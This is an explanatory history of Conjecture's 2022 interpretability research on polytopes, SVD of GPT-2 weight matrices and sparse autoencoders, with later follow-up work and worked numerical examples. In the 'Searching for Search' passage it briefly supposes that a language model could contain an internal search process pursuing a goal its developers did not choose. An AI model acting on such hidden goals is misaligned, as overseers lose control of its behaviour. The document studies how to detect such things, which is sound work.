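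Attention is harder to fit into the polytope lens. An attention head mixes vectors from different tokens in shares that it calculates from the tokens themselves, so activations at different positions multiply one another and the result isn't linear, as it would be if the shares were fixed. The paper leaves open how polytopes should work in that case, which was a serious gap for a company that mainly wanted to understand large language models.

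Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, found a partial way around both problems. Many newer models use a smooth function called Swish, which multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = 2 this number is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. Golden holds the number fixed at its current value, which leaves the linear formula 0.88x, and does the same for normalisation and the attention shares. The whole model then becomes a set of matrices, one for each input token. With standard 32-bit numbers, the matrices reproduced the model's output to within about one part in a million. Golden applied the method to models with up to 70 billion parameters. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest parts of the matrices corresponded to words about bridges and the local geography, especially the Golden Gate Bridge.

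But the matrices are valid only for the exact text from which Golden computed them. At x = 1, for example, the formula 0.88x gives 0.88, while Swish gives 0.73. In a ReLU network, one formula covers a whole polytope, so what a researcher learns about one input applies to nearby inputs in the same polytope. Golden gives up this advantage to handle smooth neurons and attention.

Averaging over many inputs can hide effects that differ between regions. The Jacobian lens, a 2026 tool for language models, averages the matrices that describe how small changes in the residual stream affect the output. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) warns that the average need not behave like any of the matrices that went into it. In the two-neuron network, a unit increase in x₂ raises the output by 1 in region 11 and lowers it by 1 in region 01. The average is 0, which suggests that x₂ has no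 effect, although it matters in both regions.

### Linear regions since 2022

The most direct follow-up in language models suggests that polytopes are much smaller than units of meaning. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activations for two prompts after a model's first layer and moved in a straight line from one to the other in 50 steps. At each step they put the intermediate activations into the model and recorded how much its output had changed. With the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again.

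Janiak and colleagues called the flat parts stable regions. A path between two dissimilar prompts usually crossed only one boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of neurons in the last layer alone switched sign. The jumps between regions were absent in untrained models and became sharper with training and in larger models. This fits the Conjecture team's idea that meaning belongs to groups of polytopes, but the groups would have to be enormous, and Janiak and colleagues found the stable regions without using spline codes.

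It is also unclear how much meaning these regions capture. When Janiak and colleagues sorted pairs of book extracts by how sharply the output jumped, the pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens, while those with the smoothest change always ended in the same token, even if the rest of the text had nothing in common. This suggests that a stable region just after the first layer may reflect little more than the last token.

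Other researchers study how regions change during training. According to *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025), a network first surrounds its training examples with many small regions to fit them. If training continues after it has fitted them all, the complexity moves away from the examples and the network starts to handle new data well. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) links this to weight decay, a common training method that discourages large weights, and reports that stronger weight decay typically leaves fewer regions near the data. These findings support the idea that boundaries reflect what a network has learned, but they concern how well it handles new data, not what its features are.

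Several papers from 2026 work with exact regions, mostly in small ReLU networks. *AffineLens* lists and counts the regions within a chosen part of the input space. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* reports the size and shape of the regions in a network with five layers of 64 neurons, trained on points that form two crescents. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* describes a method that starts from a real input and flips one digit of its code at a time to reach the neighbouring regions. This avoids listing all 2ⁿ codes, many of which correspond to inputs the network would never receive in use. The method in *REALM* is closest to Conjecture's clustering. It groups inputs by their activation patterns and fits a simple model to each group, so that people can read these models instead of the network.

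Researchers have also applied spline theory to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features. In *SplInterp* (2025), Budd, Ideami and colleagues, including Balestriero, showed that sparse autoencoders also apply one linear formula per region, where the region depends on which features are active. They also showed that sparse autoencoders generalise a standard form of clustering. Conjecture's team had noted something similar, describing its own clusters as the case in which only one feature can be active at a time.

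Budd and colleagues then asked how accurate such a method could be if each region had its own set of directions. It would reproduce the activations better than a sparse autoencoder, which uses the same directions everywhere, with some error. But the directions in one region would be unrelated to those in the next. Conjecture's team had also worried that a more exact description would leave researchers without directions that are valid everywhere.

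Language model researchers have mostly kept using those directions. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a feature broadly as a geometric structure in activation space, such as a direction or a low-dimensional curved surface. Like Conjecture's team, it looks beyond single neurons because they are often polysemantic.

### Old theory, public models and a shared draft

The team built on existing theory. Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton observed in 2010 that N ReLU neurons can divide a space into 2^N regions, each with its own linear model. In 2015 Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues clustered the codes from a small network that recognised handwritten digits. The team relied most on Balestriero and Baraniuk's 2018 spline theory, in which a ReLU is the larger of two linear formulas, 0 and wx + b. Interpretability researchers, especially those studying language models, had mostly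 overlooked this work. The team's contribution was to connect it with polysemanticity and test the connection.

The experiments used text from EleutherAI's dataset, the Pile, whose biomedical papers help to explain why the clusters included medical trials and DNA sequences. The team used two models from outside EleutherAI that anyone could download, GPT-2 and InceptionV1, although Leahy had said in April that Conjecture would benefit from training its own. It chose InceptionV1 because earlier interpretability researchers had studied it closely, but then found that the common PyTorch version contained a normalisation step missing from the original. GPT-2 small is less than a hundredth the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, which Black had helped to build partly so that researchers could study the internals of large networks.

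Before publication, the team sought comments from people outside Conjecture as well as its own staff. The acknowledgements list seventeen outsiders, including Chris Olah and Nelson Elhage of Anthropic, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and EleutherAI's third founder, Leo Gao. The team partly kept EleutherAI's habit of discussing unfinished work with outsiders. At EleutherAI, though, anyone could read the channels and join in, whereas the Conjecture team chose whom to ask, and other readers could respond only once the post was finished.

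The team wrote in the paper that it was not sure polytopes were worth the trouble. In its retrospective that November, Conjecture called the current practical usefulness of polytopes "negligible". It judged interpretability research by whether it let people do something concrete that they could not do before, and it saw no clear way to use polytopes to interpret a network better. It also thought the team had spent too long collecting feedback and polishing the paper, and could have published sooner.

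## Reading and editing weight matrices with singular value decomposition

In late November 2022, two months after the polytope paper first appeared, Beren Millidge and Sid Black posted a much simpler way to look for features. They examined GPT-2's weight matrices, which stay the same for every input, instead of its activations. They split each matrix into components using singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique from linear algebra. They could often tell what a component was about by reading a short list of words, and they could delete it from the model, which made the method more practical than polytopes.

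### Splitting a matrix into components

A matrix turns one vector into another. SVD writes any matrix M as a sum:

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component measures how far the input points along the direction vᵢ, multiplies the result by the number sᵢ, and writes that amount along the direction uᵢ. The numbers sᵢ, called singular values, are never negative, and by convention the largest comes first. The directions are called singular vectors. The reading directions vᵢ are at right angles to one another, as are the writing directions uᵢ.

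Take the matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]], whose rows are (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its singular values are 3 and 1. The first component reads and writes along the diagonal (1, 1), and the second along the other diagonal, (1, −1):

[[2, 1], [1, 2]] = [[1.5, 1.5], [1.5, 1.5]] + [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]

The whole matrix turns the input (3, 1) into (7, 5). The first component contributes (6, 6) and the second (1, −1). Deleting the first component leaves [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]], which turns (3, 1) into (1, −1). Every output of the edited matrix is a multiple of (1, −1), and the part of the input along (1, 1) has no effect.

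In this example, each component reads and writes along the same direction because the matrix is symmetric. A network's weight matrices are not symmetric, so a component can read along one direction and write along another.

### Translating directions into words

In GPT-2 medium, the model that Millidge and Black studied most closely, the residual stream has 1,024 dimensions, so each singular vector is a list of 1,024 numbers that a person can't interpret directly. At the end of its calculation, the model scores each of about 50,000 tokens by multiplying the entries of its final vector by the matching entries of a vector stored for that token, then adding up the products. Millidge and Black scored the tokens against each singular vector in the same way and read off the top ones. They didn't need to run the model on any text.

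Suppose the stream had only two dimensions and the vocabulary three tokens, "the" at (1, 1), "fire" at (1, −1) and "ice" at (−1, 1). The first writing direction of the matrix above is (1, 1), ignoring its length. It gives "the" a score of 2 and the other two tokens 0. The second direction, (1, −1), gives "fire" 2, "ice" −2 and "the" 0. The first component is therefore about a common word, and the second contrasts fire with ice. Reversing both the reading and the writing direction of a component leaves the matrix unchanged, so either end can count as positive. Millidge and Black looked at the tokens at both ends.

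They applied the method to attention heads and MLPs. In a head, the OV matrix (for output and value) determines what the head copies and writes. This matrix compresses the stream's 1,024 numbers into 64 and then expands them again, so its rank, the number of components with a singular value above zero, is at most 64.

An MLP has an input matrix, which maps the residual stream to 4,096 neurons, and an output matrix, which maps the neurons back to the stream. The method can translate only the stream's side of each matrix into words, because combinations of neurons don't correspond to entries in the vocabulary. It can therefore suggest what an MLP reads and what it writes, but not which input leads to which output.

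### What the components were about

The clearest examples came from attention heads in layer 22, the second-to-last layer. One head was about writing and the media. Its second component was about writing, the next two about recordings, two more about journals and newspapers, and the seventh about social media, especially Twitter. Another head covered groups of people, such as musicians and sports teams. A third was mostly about places, though one of its components was about computer operating systems. In layer 19, a head about law had separate components for lawsuits, prisons, insurance and marriage.

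Some heads had no single theme. One in layer 22 had separate components for frost, rain, the undead and dogs, and another consisted mostly of punctuation and lists with no obvious meaning. In some components the two ends were opposites, such as fire and ice. Millidge and Black thought this made sense because a text about one is less likely to be about the other, so the two would seldom interfere.

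The first component was usually disappointing, as it tended to have the most frequent tokens at one end and the rarest at the other. Davis Brown, who had earlier applied SVD to image networks, commented that the top direction in those networks was similarly general, often a texture like fur that many classes of image share. A later reader noticed that the rare tokens in the post included "GoldMagikarp", a fragment of a username that researchers had since linked to bizarre behaviour in GPT models.

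MLPs covered more topics than heads did, and their components stayed meaningful until roughly the hundredth, while those of the OV matrices often became hard to interpret before the fiftieth. Millidge and Black attributed this to size, since an MLP matrix has close to its full 1,024 components and a head has at most 64. Most components in the first five or so layers made little sense. The ones that could be interpreted were often about grammar or spelling, such as adverbs ending in "-ly" or fragments of words.

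### Labelling by hand and by machine

Millidge and Black estimated that 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors were highly interpretable in the later layers. To check this more systematically, they judged whether each of 40 directions in each of GPT-2 medium's 24 MLP input matrices was interpretable. The 960 judgements took about six hours. They accepted a direction if about 70–80% of its top tokens shared a theme, and rejected most doubtful cases, including directions with two clear themes.

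The share of interpretable directions rose almost steadily from early to late layers. Within a matrix, the share was low for the first direction, highest for the middle directions and lower again towards the end.

Labelling the directions by hand would have taken too long. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, and labelling 50 directions for each, or 19,200 in total, would have taken about 100 hours. GPT-2 XL would have taken about 330 hours. Conjecture's April agenda had suggested training a language model to label neurons, and Millidge and Black now tried using an existing model, GPT-3, to label directions.

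They presented the task to GPT-3 as a verbal aptitude test, asking it to name what a list of words had in common or say that there was nothing. Its answers depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. If one example was about fire, GPT-3 tended to give fire as the theme of other lists too. It invented themes for random lists when too many of the examples had a theme, and found no themes at all when too many had none. Asking several times and choosing the best answer didn't help, because the version they used, text-davinci-002, kept giving the same answer. They suspected that the cause was the mode collapse janus had described earlier that month.

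To catch invented themes, they added a second prompt that had GPT-3 check whether a proposed theme fitted the list. They counted a direction as interpretable only if GPT-3 had found a theme and the theme passed this check. They ran this on the first 30 directions of every MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, medium and large. The share of interpretable directions typically rose from 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones.

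The two methods gave similar results for depth but not for the order of the components. With hand labelling, the share of directions with a theme peaked in the middle of the list. With GPT-3, it stayed at about 70–80% from the first direction to the thirtieth, which Millidge and Black called a major inconsistency. Part of the difference may be due to GPT-3's tendency to find themes where there were none, which they admitted the verifier had only partly corrected. They had no correct answers to compare either method with, and sometimes preferred GPT-3's label to their own. The exact percentages therefore mean little, although the results of both methods suggest that a large share of the directions have a theme.

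Millidge and Black also applied the procedure to matrices of random numbers and found no themes. This rules out the possibility that any direction would produce a sensible list of words, but it doesn't show that singular vectors work better than other directions from the same trained matrix. They also compared singular vectors with single neurons and found that most neurons gave mixed lists, but they didn't publish counts.

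Even a sensible list may simply reflect which words tend to appear together. A reader pointed out that search engineers had long used SVD on tables of how often each word occurs in each document, and that this too produces recognisable topics. GPT-2 may have absorbed the same statistics. Millidge and Black suggested much the same for the early layers, where they often saw loose groups of words that might come from the same kind of text, such as sports reports.

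### Searching for fire and deleting it

The method can also start from words and find the matching directions. The program turns a user's words into a vector and looks for singular vectors that point in a similar direction. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Millidge and Black kept matches above 0.15. When they entered words about fire, the search found the fire component in layer 22, along with directions for ice and rain that had strongly negative similarities.

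Translating tokens into a vector loses a lot of information. Even when the researchers entered a singular vector's own top tokens, the resulting vector had a similarity of only about 0.5 to the original. A search could therefore miss a relevant component, and they did not measure how often this happened.

Deleting a component takes one subtraction:

new M = M − sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

In the three-token example, removing the fire-and-ice component leaves [[1.5, 1.5], [1.5, 1.5]]. This matrix's output is always a multiple of (1, 1), so it can no longer favour "fire" over "ice". Other editing methods, such as ROME, which rewrites individual facts, have to find a suitable weight change by trial and improvement.

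Millidge and Black first deleted a writing-related component from a head's weight matrix and decomposed the matrix again. The other components remained, which follows from the algebra. They then ran a more informative test of whether deleting components changed the whole model's behavior. They gave GPT-2 a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire" and deleted one component at a time from a head in layer 22. Deleting the fire component lowered the probability of "fire" much more than deleting others did, and deleting the ice component raised it.

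Even so, one deletion rarely changed the model's overall behavior. Many heads and MLPs have similar effects, and they all add their results to the same stream. If ten components each add 0.5 to the score for "fire", deleting one lowers the total from 5 to 4.5. If the next-best word scores 4, "fire" still ranks first. Millidge and Black hoped to combine several deletions but had not yet found a way to choose them.

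Readers suggested stronger tests. One proposed removing every direction that writes "fire" straight to the output, then measuring how much worse the model became at sentences where "fire" was the right next word. Another asked what would happen if Millidge and Black deleted all the interpretable components, or all the others. They had not tried this, and suspected it would damage the network too much to be informative. The published fire experiment shows that a component's word list can predict which words a deletion will affect, but not how much of the model's behaviour such components explain.

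### Objections to the method

When two singular values are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can greatly change the corresponding singular vectors. The matrices [[2.01, 0], [0, 1.99]] and [[2, 0.01], [0.01, 2]] differ by only 0.01 in each entry, and both have singular values of 2.01 and 1.99. But the first matrix's singular vectors lie along the axes, while the second's lie along the diagonals. If the two values are exactly equal, any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane can serve as the singular vectors. A reader saw that the singular values in one of the post's graphs looked almost identical and concluded that the vectors were probably arbitrary mixtures.

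The graph was misleading because it also showed the values beyond the sixty-fourth, which are practically zero and compressed the rest of the scale. When Millidge and Black redrew it, the first 64 values declined fairly evenly, which answers the objection at least for this head. However, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, the manual page for a popular software library's version of the method, warns that numerical instability makes results differ between devices and that the library's default settings reproduce the original post poorly.

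More fundamentally, SVD cannot return more directions than the matrix's rank, so it cannot recover all the features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues found five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions. SVD could return at most two directions there, and they would have to be perpendicular, but no two of the five features are. Millidge and Black accepted this, but thought that if a network placed related features close together, a singular vector might be a useful average of them. Conjecture already had a parallel project on sparse coding, which can return more directions than there are dimensions.

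Millidge and Black also couldn't rule out that the network worked with mixtures of several singular vectors. SVD finds the directions in which a matrix has the strongest effect, but those directions are irrelevant if the inputs never point that way. The weights describe what a matrix could do with any input, so finding out what it does with a particular text requires looking at activations. But inspecting weights takes little computation, and they compared it to checking a program's source code before running it. They imagined it as a first line of defence against harmful behaviour.

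The method failed on the weights that determine which words an attention head attends to. Millidge and Black supposed that these weights deal mostly with grammar and position. For example, a head that attends to whatever followed the current word earlier in the text does the same thing for every word, so no list of words would describe it.

### A linear result after the polytope paper

The post concluded that its results gave relatively strong support to the idea that features are directions. One reader asked how this fitted with the polytope paper, which Black and Millidge had also worked on and which had stressed the limits of that idea. The reply was that the two didn't really fit together, because the new method assumed linear directions, and that the team was trying different perspectives without being committed to any.

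The SVD post and the polytope paper conflict less than this suggests, because a weight matrix is linear by definition and the post did not examine the thresholds that act between one matrix and the next. They could both be right if thresholds turn one set of meaningful directions into another, as Neel Nanda had argued in reply to the polytope paper. Millidge and Black made a similar argument, pointing out that, apart from LayerNorm, every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream by matrix multiplication.

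For the same reason, though, the results support linear features less strongly than the post implied. SVD can find only directions, so it would have missed any feature not represented as one. The hand labelling also found directions with two clear themes, and Millidge and Black noted that pure directions therefore could not be a complete explanation.

### Borrowed ideas and a public notebook

The post combined several existing methods. In 2020 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist had introduced the logit lens, which translates the residual stream into words after each layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Anthropic's 2021 account of transformers had shown that an attention head's value and output weights act as a single matrix. Dar and colleagues had applied the logit lens's translation to weight matrices instead of activations, as described in the survey *A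 Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). Millidge and Black tried their code and thought the published examples were cherry-picked. Millidge and Black's main contribution was to decompose the matrices before translating them.

Millidge and Black published a notebook that anyone could run in a web browser, and put the code and data on GitHub. They encouraged readers to explore other layers, and readers found mistakes, including the misleading graph. One reader noticed that the pictures for two different heads were identical, and Millidge and Black replaced them. This was closer to EleutherAI's way of working than the long round of private comments on the polytope paper. One reader still thought the post was too polished and asked for shorter, more frequent posts, which Conjecture promised.

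A forum commenter argued that singular vectors were the least interesting directions, because a symmetric matrix only stretches them. On EleutherAI's server, a user named zfurman then explained SVD to the commenter in terms of where a matrix reads from and where it writes to. The commenter returned to the forum, withdrew the objection and shared the explanation.

### Replications and the question of size

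Other researchers soon reused the method. *Traveling Words* (2023) examined what heads read as well as what they write. It found no interpretable heads in layer 0 and one in layer 5, which concerned politics and chemistry. In layer 11, all but three heads were interpretable. This agrees with Millidge and Black's finding that later layers are easier to interpret. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) identified heads that specialised in computer code or in languages other than English, then used SVD to show that some of them wrote words on closely related topics. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applied the method to CLIP, which matches images with text. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) decomposed the matrix that produces a language model's final scores, again using only the weights and the vocabulary.

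Millidge and Black had looked only at the largest components. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. It compared the singular values in BERT, Llama-8B and EleutherAI's Pythia with those expected of random matrices. The largest values departed from the random pattern, as expected after training, but so did the smallest. The singular vectors for both the largest and smallest values also overlapped with important directions in the models' activations.

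*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025), a NeurIPS paper, identifies which components matter for a given task. The researchers decomposed the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and assigned each component a strength between 0 and 1. Training then lowered as many strengths as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. One task was to continue sentences like "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", where the answer is Jerry.

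For this task, the program kept about 9% of the components. The reduced model was right 70% of the time, against 79% for the full model. The selected components preserved the predictions much better than an equal number chosen at random or by the size of their singular values. On another task, comparing numbers, the reduced model gave the same answer as the original only 33% of the time, so the claim that pruning had little effect does not hold for every task.

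Ahmad and colleagues also decomposed one head that earlier researchers had treated as a single unit that copied the right name. Its first component responded mainly to the first token of a text. The seventh separated people from actions, with scores of 2.9 for "Jerry" and −4.2 for "gave". The twenty-eighth responded to names, usually more strongly at their first mention. Analyzing the head as a whole would not have revealed any of this.

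In a task about pronouns, Ahmad and colleagues could switch the model between "he" and "she" every time by changing the strength of one direction. This result was much cleaner than Millidge and Black's fire deletion, though the model had only two words to choose from. Ahmad and colleagues conceded that they had no formal justification for assuming that singular vectors correspond to separate functions, and that they had tested only one small model on standard tasks.

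In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) propose cutting a matrix into blocks of columns and decomposing each block separately. They measured the share of a layer's actual output along each direction, minus the share for a random direction. In an MLP in the middle of Google's Gemma-2-2B, this averaged 12.2% for directions from the blocks and 1.5% for directions from the whole matrix.

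This comparison favors the blocks. With the default settings, the method takes 36 directions from such a matrix. When they come from the whole matrix, they are perpendicular, so their shares cannot add up to more than 100%, and the average cannot exceed 2.8%. Different blocks can return nearly the same direction many times, and it counts each time. The result shows that the blocks often yield directions the layer uses heavily, but not that they explain more of its output. Manvi and Tajreen do not claim that their directions have meanings a person could name.

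### Why singular vectors might match features

Most of this work assumed that singular vectors correspond to features without explaining why they should. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied the weights that determine which tokens a head attends to, which Millidge and Black had been unable to interpret. They trained a small network to store 20 features in ten dimensions, with an attention head that had to respond when one token contained a particular feature and another token contained a second. After training, the head's top pair of singular vectors aligned with these two features.

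The head has to give this pair of features a high score and every other pair a low one, which pulls its strongest reading directions towards the two features. The network also made the remaining features perpendicular to the important ones, because that reduced interference. The same thing happened with 20 important pairs among 100 features in 50 dimensions. This partly answers the objection about superposition, because the few features that matter to one head can still be perpendicular. When the head had to handle more features than it had dimensions, some features shared a singular vector.

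In a real model nobody knows the features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested an indirect prediction. If singular vectors match features, only a few of them should account for a head's attention to any one token. For heads in Pythia-160M with known roles in the task about names, one to four singular vectors usually accounted for it. The effect disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values. Millidge and Black's random matrices did not provide this control because they contained nothing the model had learned.

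The largest contributions often came from components with some of the smallest singular values, which again suggests that size is a poor guide to importance. The vectors were useful here even though Millidge and Black had been unable to translate this type of matrix into words, so the problem may have been with the translation rather than with SVD. Franco and colleagues could also watch the pattern develop during training, because EleutherAI had released partly trained versions of Pythia.

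Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak proposed a similar approach for MLPs at the 2026 ICML conference. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* treats each component of an MLP matrix as a detector that responds to a pattern in the input, paired with an effector that determines what the component writes. It then measures each component's direct contribution to a prediction. Because SVD needs no training, this was orders of magnitude faster on GPT-2 models than methods that first train a second network to imitate the model. But, because it uses SVD, it can only find components that are perpendicular to each other.

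### Learning the components instead

Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, who had both worked on the polytope paper, later looked for a way around that restriction with Lucius Bushnaq and others. From 2025 they developed parameter decomposition, which also writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple read-and-write pieces. But the pieces need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. An algebraic formula no longer determines the pieces, so a training program has to find them.

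The program looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, with only a few necessary for any one input. Pieces count as unnecessary only if removing any combination of them leaves the result unchanged. For example, if one piece adds 1 to a score and another subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score, so both count as necessary. Without this requirement, the program could create pieces that cancel out and play no real part in the model.

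In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) applied the latest version of the method to a whole four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of EleutherAI's Pile. Earlier versions removed random combinations of pieces. The new one searches for the combinations whose removal does the most damage and trains the pieces to withstand it. It split 24 matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205, or 2.1%, mattered for each token. In one attention layer, one piece responded to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another to forms of the verb "to be". Most pieces in the matrices that control which tokens that layer's heads attend to were spread over several heads, so decomposing each head separately, as Millidge and Black had done, would have divided them.

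The decomposition is still imperfect. With all its pieces in place, the model predicted text almost as well as the original, but when each piece was weighted by its estimated importance for a token, the model did no better than the original had after 9% of its training. The pieces held up reasonably well against 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, but not against 160. Braun and colleagues doubt that complete resistance to such searches would be desirable.

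Braun and colleagues also used the pieces to edit the model by hand. They rewrote the part that predicts emoticons, and the change had the effect they expected. Millidge and Black had hoped for edits of this kind. But parameter decomposition needs its own training run, whereas SVD takes one calculation per matrix and works on any model whose weights are available. Braun and colleagues' model was also smaller than GPT-2 small.

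## Short experiments and sparse autoencoders in late 2022

Conjecture published a retrospective on 23 November 2022, within days of Millidge and Black's post on weight matrices. It said its researchers were replacing long studies with short cycles of trying something quickly, looking at the result and deciding what to do next. It claimed that the interpretability team had learned more in the previous two months than in its first six.

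Conjecture gave no measure of this. The first six months roughly coincided with the polytope project, which the company thought it had polished for too long, and the two months began when that work appeared on the forum. The claim is plausible, since the team's next two projects produced methods that other researchers could use straight away. But the work from the slow period was also useful, as the team had already described its polytope clusters as the simplest case of sparse coding, the method behind its most successful post that winter.

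Conjecture also promised to publish sooner and more often, accepting that some posts would be imperfect or even stupid. It had polished its work partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment, and it now called this a bad policy. It had also concluded from conversations with interpretability researchers elsewhere that the field had many short, unpublished experiments worth sharing.

This resembles how EleutherAI worked. A month earlier, Phang and colleagues had written that the Discord server's informal tone made people comfortable sharing half-supported guesses and negative results, and that ideas there turned into experiments so quickly that people took the discussions more seriously. But in its retrospective, Conjecture attributes the change to its own wasted months and does not mention EleutherAI when explaining it, so the resemblance is not a documented return to old habits.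 The resemblance was also only partial, since outsiders still saw Conjecture's experiments only after the team had written them up.

The work did not become less polished right away. The weight-matrix post, which one reader found too polished, came from the same month.

### Two short posts

Eric Winsor's *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, from the same weeks, was a brief summary of an interactive notebook. Winsor showed that LayerNorm, which rescales the vector in the residual stream, can do real computation when a network first shifts or stretches its inputs. Researchers had often treated it only as a way to keep training stable. For example, three points on a circle of radius 1 could represent temperature with their first coordinate: (−1, 0) is very cold, (1, 0) is very hot and (0, 1) is mild. Adding 2 to the first coordinate and rescaling each point to length 1 sends both extremes to (1, 0) and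 the mild point to about (0.89, 0.45). This folds the circle, so the network can tell extreme temperatures from mild ones. Winsor also trained small networks that used rescaling in place of ReLUs, and they learned to separate two intertwined spirals. It was unclear how much of this happens in large models. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, reports that further training can remove LayerNorm from every GPT-2 model with only a small loss of accuracy. Those models evidently don't need this kind of computation, and researchers can study the simpler versions.

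In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) asked whether a language model could contain a search process, meaning a procedure that looks through possible answers or plans for one that meets a goal, but they reported no results. Many alignment researchers feared that such a process might pursue a goal its developers had not chosen. NicholasKees and janus argued that nobody knew what to look for, because a search need not list complete solutions. For example, chess masters remember groups of pieces as single units, and travellers know that almost any distant trip requires a flight before they have settled the details. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers and cannot send information back to an earlier one, so it would have to learn a separate copy of any routine it used repeatedly for one prediction. NicholasKees and janus suggested training models on mazes or chess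 games, and building tools that reveal many things at once instead of testing one narrow guess. *Understanding Search in Transformers* describes how a former colleague at Conjecture continued the work on small models trained on spatial tasks. A reply, *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024), concluded that the question had so many conceptual problems that it might not be worth pursuing.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

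In mid-December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which they labelled an interim research report. They tried one of the simplest forms of sparse coding, a method that describes each input as a combination of a few items from a large collection. Unlike SVD, sparse coding can find more directions than there are dimensions. Neuroscientists had used it since the 1990s to model the visual cortex, and Zeyu Yun and colleagues had applied it to language models in 2021.

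A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one neuron for each feature it can learn. It takes in a vector of activations, x, from the network under study, and tries to reproduce it:

c = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …

Each coefficient cᵢ says how strongly a learned feature is present, and dᵢ is that feature's direction. The directions together form a dictionary. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to make this loss as small as possible:

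loss = |x − x̂|² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and α sets its strength. Every direction must have length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty without using fewer features, by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller.

Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). When only the second feature is present, with strength 2, the activations are (−1.2, 1.6). A dictionary of the three true directions reproduces them exactly, as 2 × (−0.6, 0.8). A dictionary of right, left, up and down also reproduces them exactly, as 1.2 × left plus 1.6 × up. But the coefficients add up to 2 with the true dictionary and 2.8 with the other, so if α is 0.1, the penalties are 0.2 and 0.28. The true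 dictionary therefore has the lower loss, even though the loss is calculated without using the true features.

The autoencoder also has to calculate the coefficients. Here it can use the three directions as the rows of W and set b to zero. For (−1.2, 1.6), the sums are −1.2, 2 and −0.56, which the ReLU turns into the correct coefficients, 0, 2 and 0. But if the first two features are both present with strength 1, the activations are (0.4, 0.8), and the same calculation gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0. The method works best when few features are active together, or when there are enough dimensions to keep them from interfering much.

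### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so the team first tested the method on artificial data. They chose 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as the features and made each data point by adding up a few of them, five on average, with strengths between 0 and 1. They made some features more common than others and gave the autoencoder only the resulting sums.

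To measure recovery, the team found the highest cosine similarity between each true feature and any learned direction, then averaged these maxima. A perfect dictionary scores 1, whatever order its directions are in. In the two-dimensional example, the right-left-up-down dictionary matches the first feature exactly and the other two with a similarity of 0.8, so it scores 0.87. A wrong dictionary scores this high only because, in two dimensions, every direction is fairly close to one of the four learned ones. Surplus directions don't lower the score, so a dictionary could also score well while containing several copies of one feature.

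With a suitable penalty, the autoencoder recovered nearly all the features. Values of α from about 0.03 to 0.3 worked when the dictionary had 512 entries. If the penalty was too weak, the autoencoder could reproduce the data accurately from the wrong features, so a low reconstruction error did not show that it had found the right ones. Dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary also worked, which was encouraging because the right size would be unknown in practice. The team and a couple of other researchers they asked had not expected such a simple method to find the true features. A textbook by John Wright and Yi Ma contains a related proof, though.

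Larger dictionaries seemed to need a larger α, partly because the team had divided the sparsity penalty by the number of entries in the dictionary. Doubling the dictionary's size therefore halved the penalty on the same coefficients unless α also doubled. Sharkey later called this choice "pretty silly" because it made good settings harder to find. Logan Riggs, who worked on the follow-up paper, is credited with spotting the problem.

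The artificial data were also probably easier to work with than real activations. They had only twice as many features as dimensions, and the team acknowledged that real networks might have far more. The team had tried to make some features tend to occur together, but a reader pointed out that their procedure correlated only how common the features were, so the presence of one feature gave no information about whether another was present. Correlated features later proved to be one of the method's main difficulties.

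### A weaker result on a language model

The team needed signs of success that it could use on a real network, where the true features are unknown. On the artificial data, some learned features never activated when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. As the penalty's strength, α, increased, the reconstruction error stayed almost level over the useful range and then jumped. Separately trained dictionaries also agreed best when the smaller one was the right size, since only one set of features is correct and dictionaries can go wrong in many different ways.

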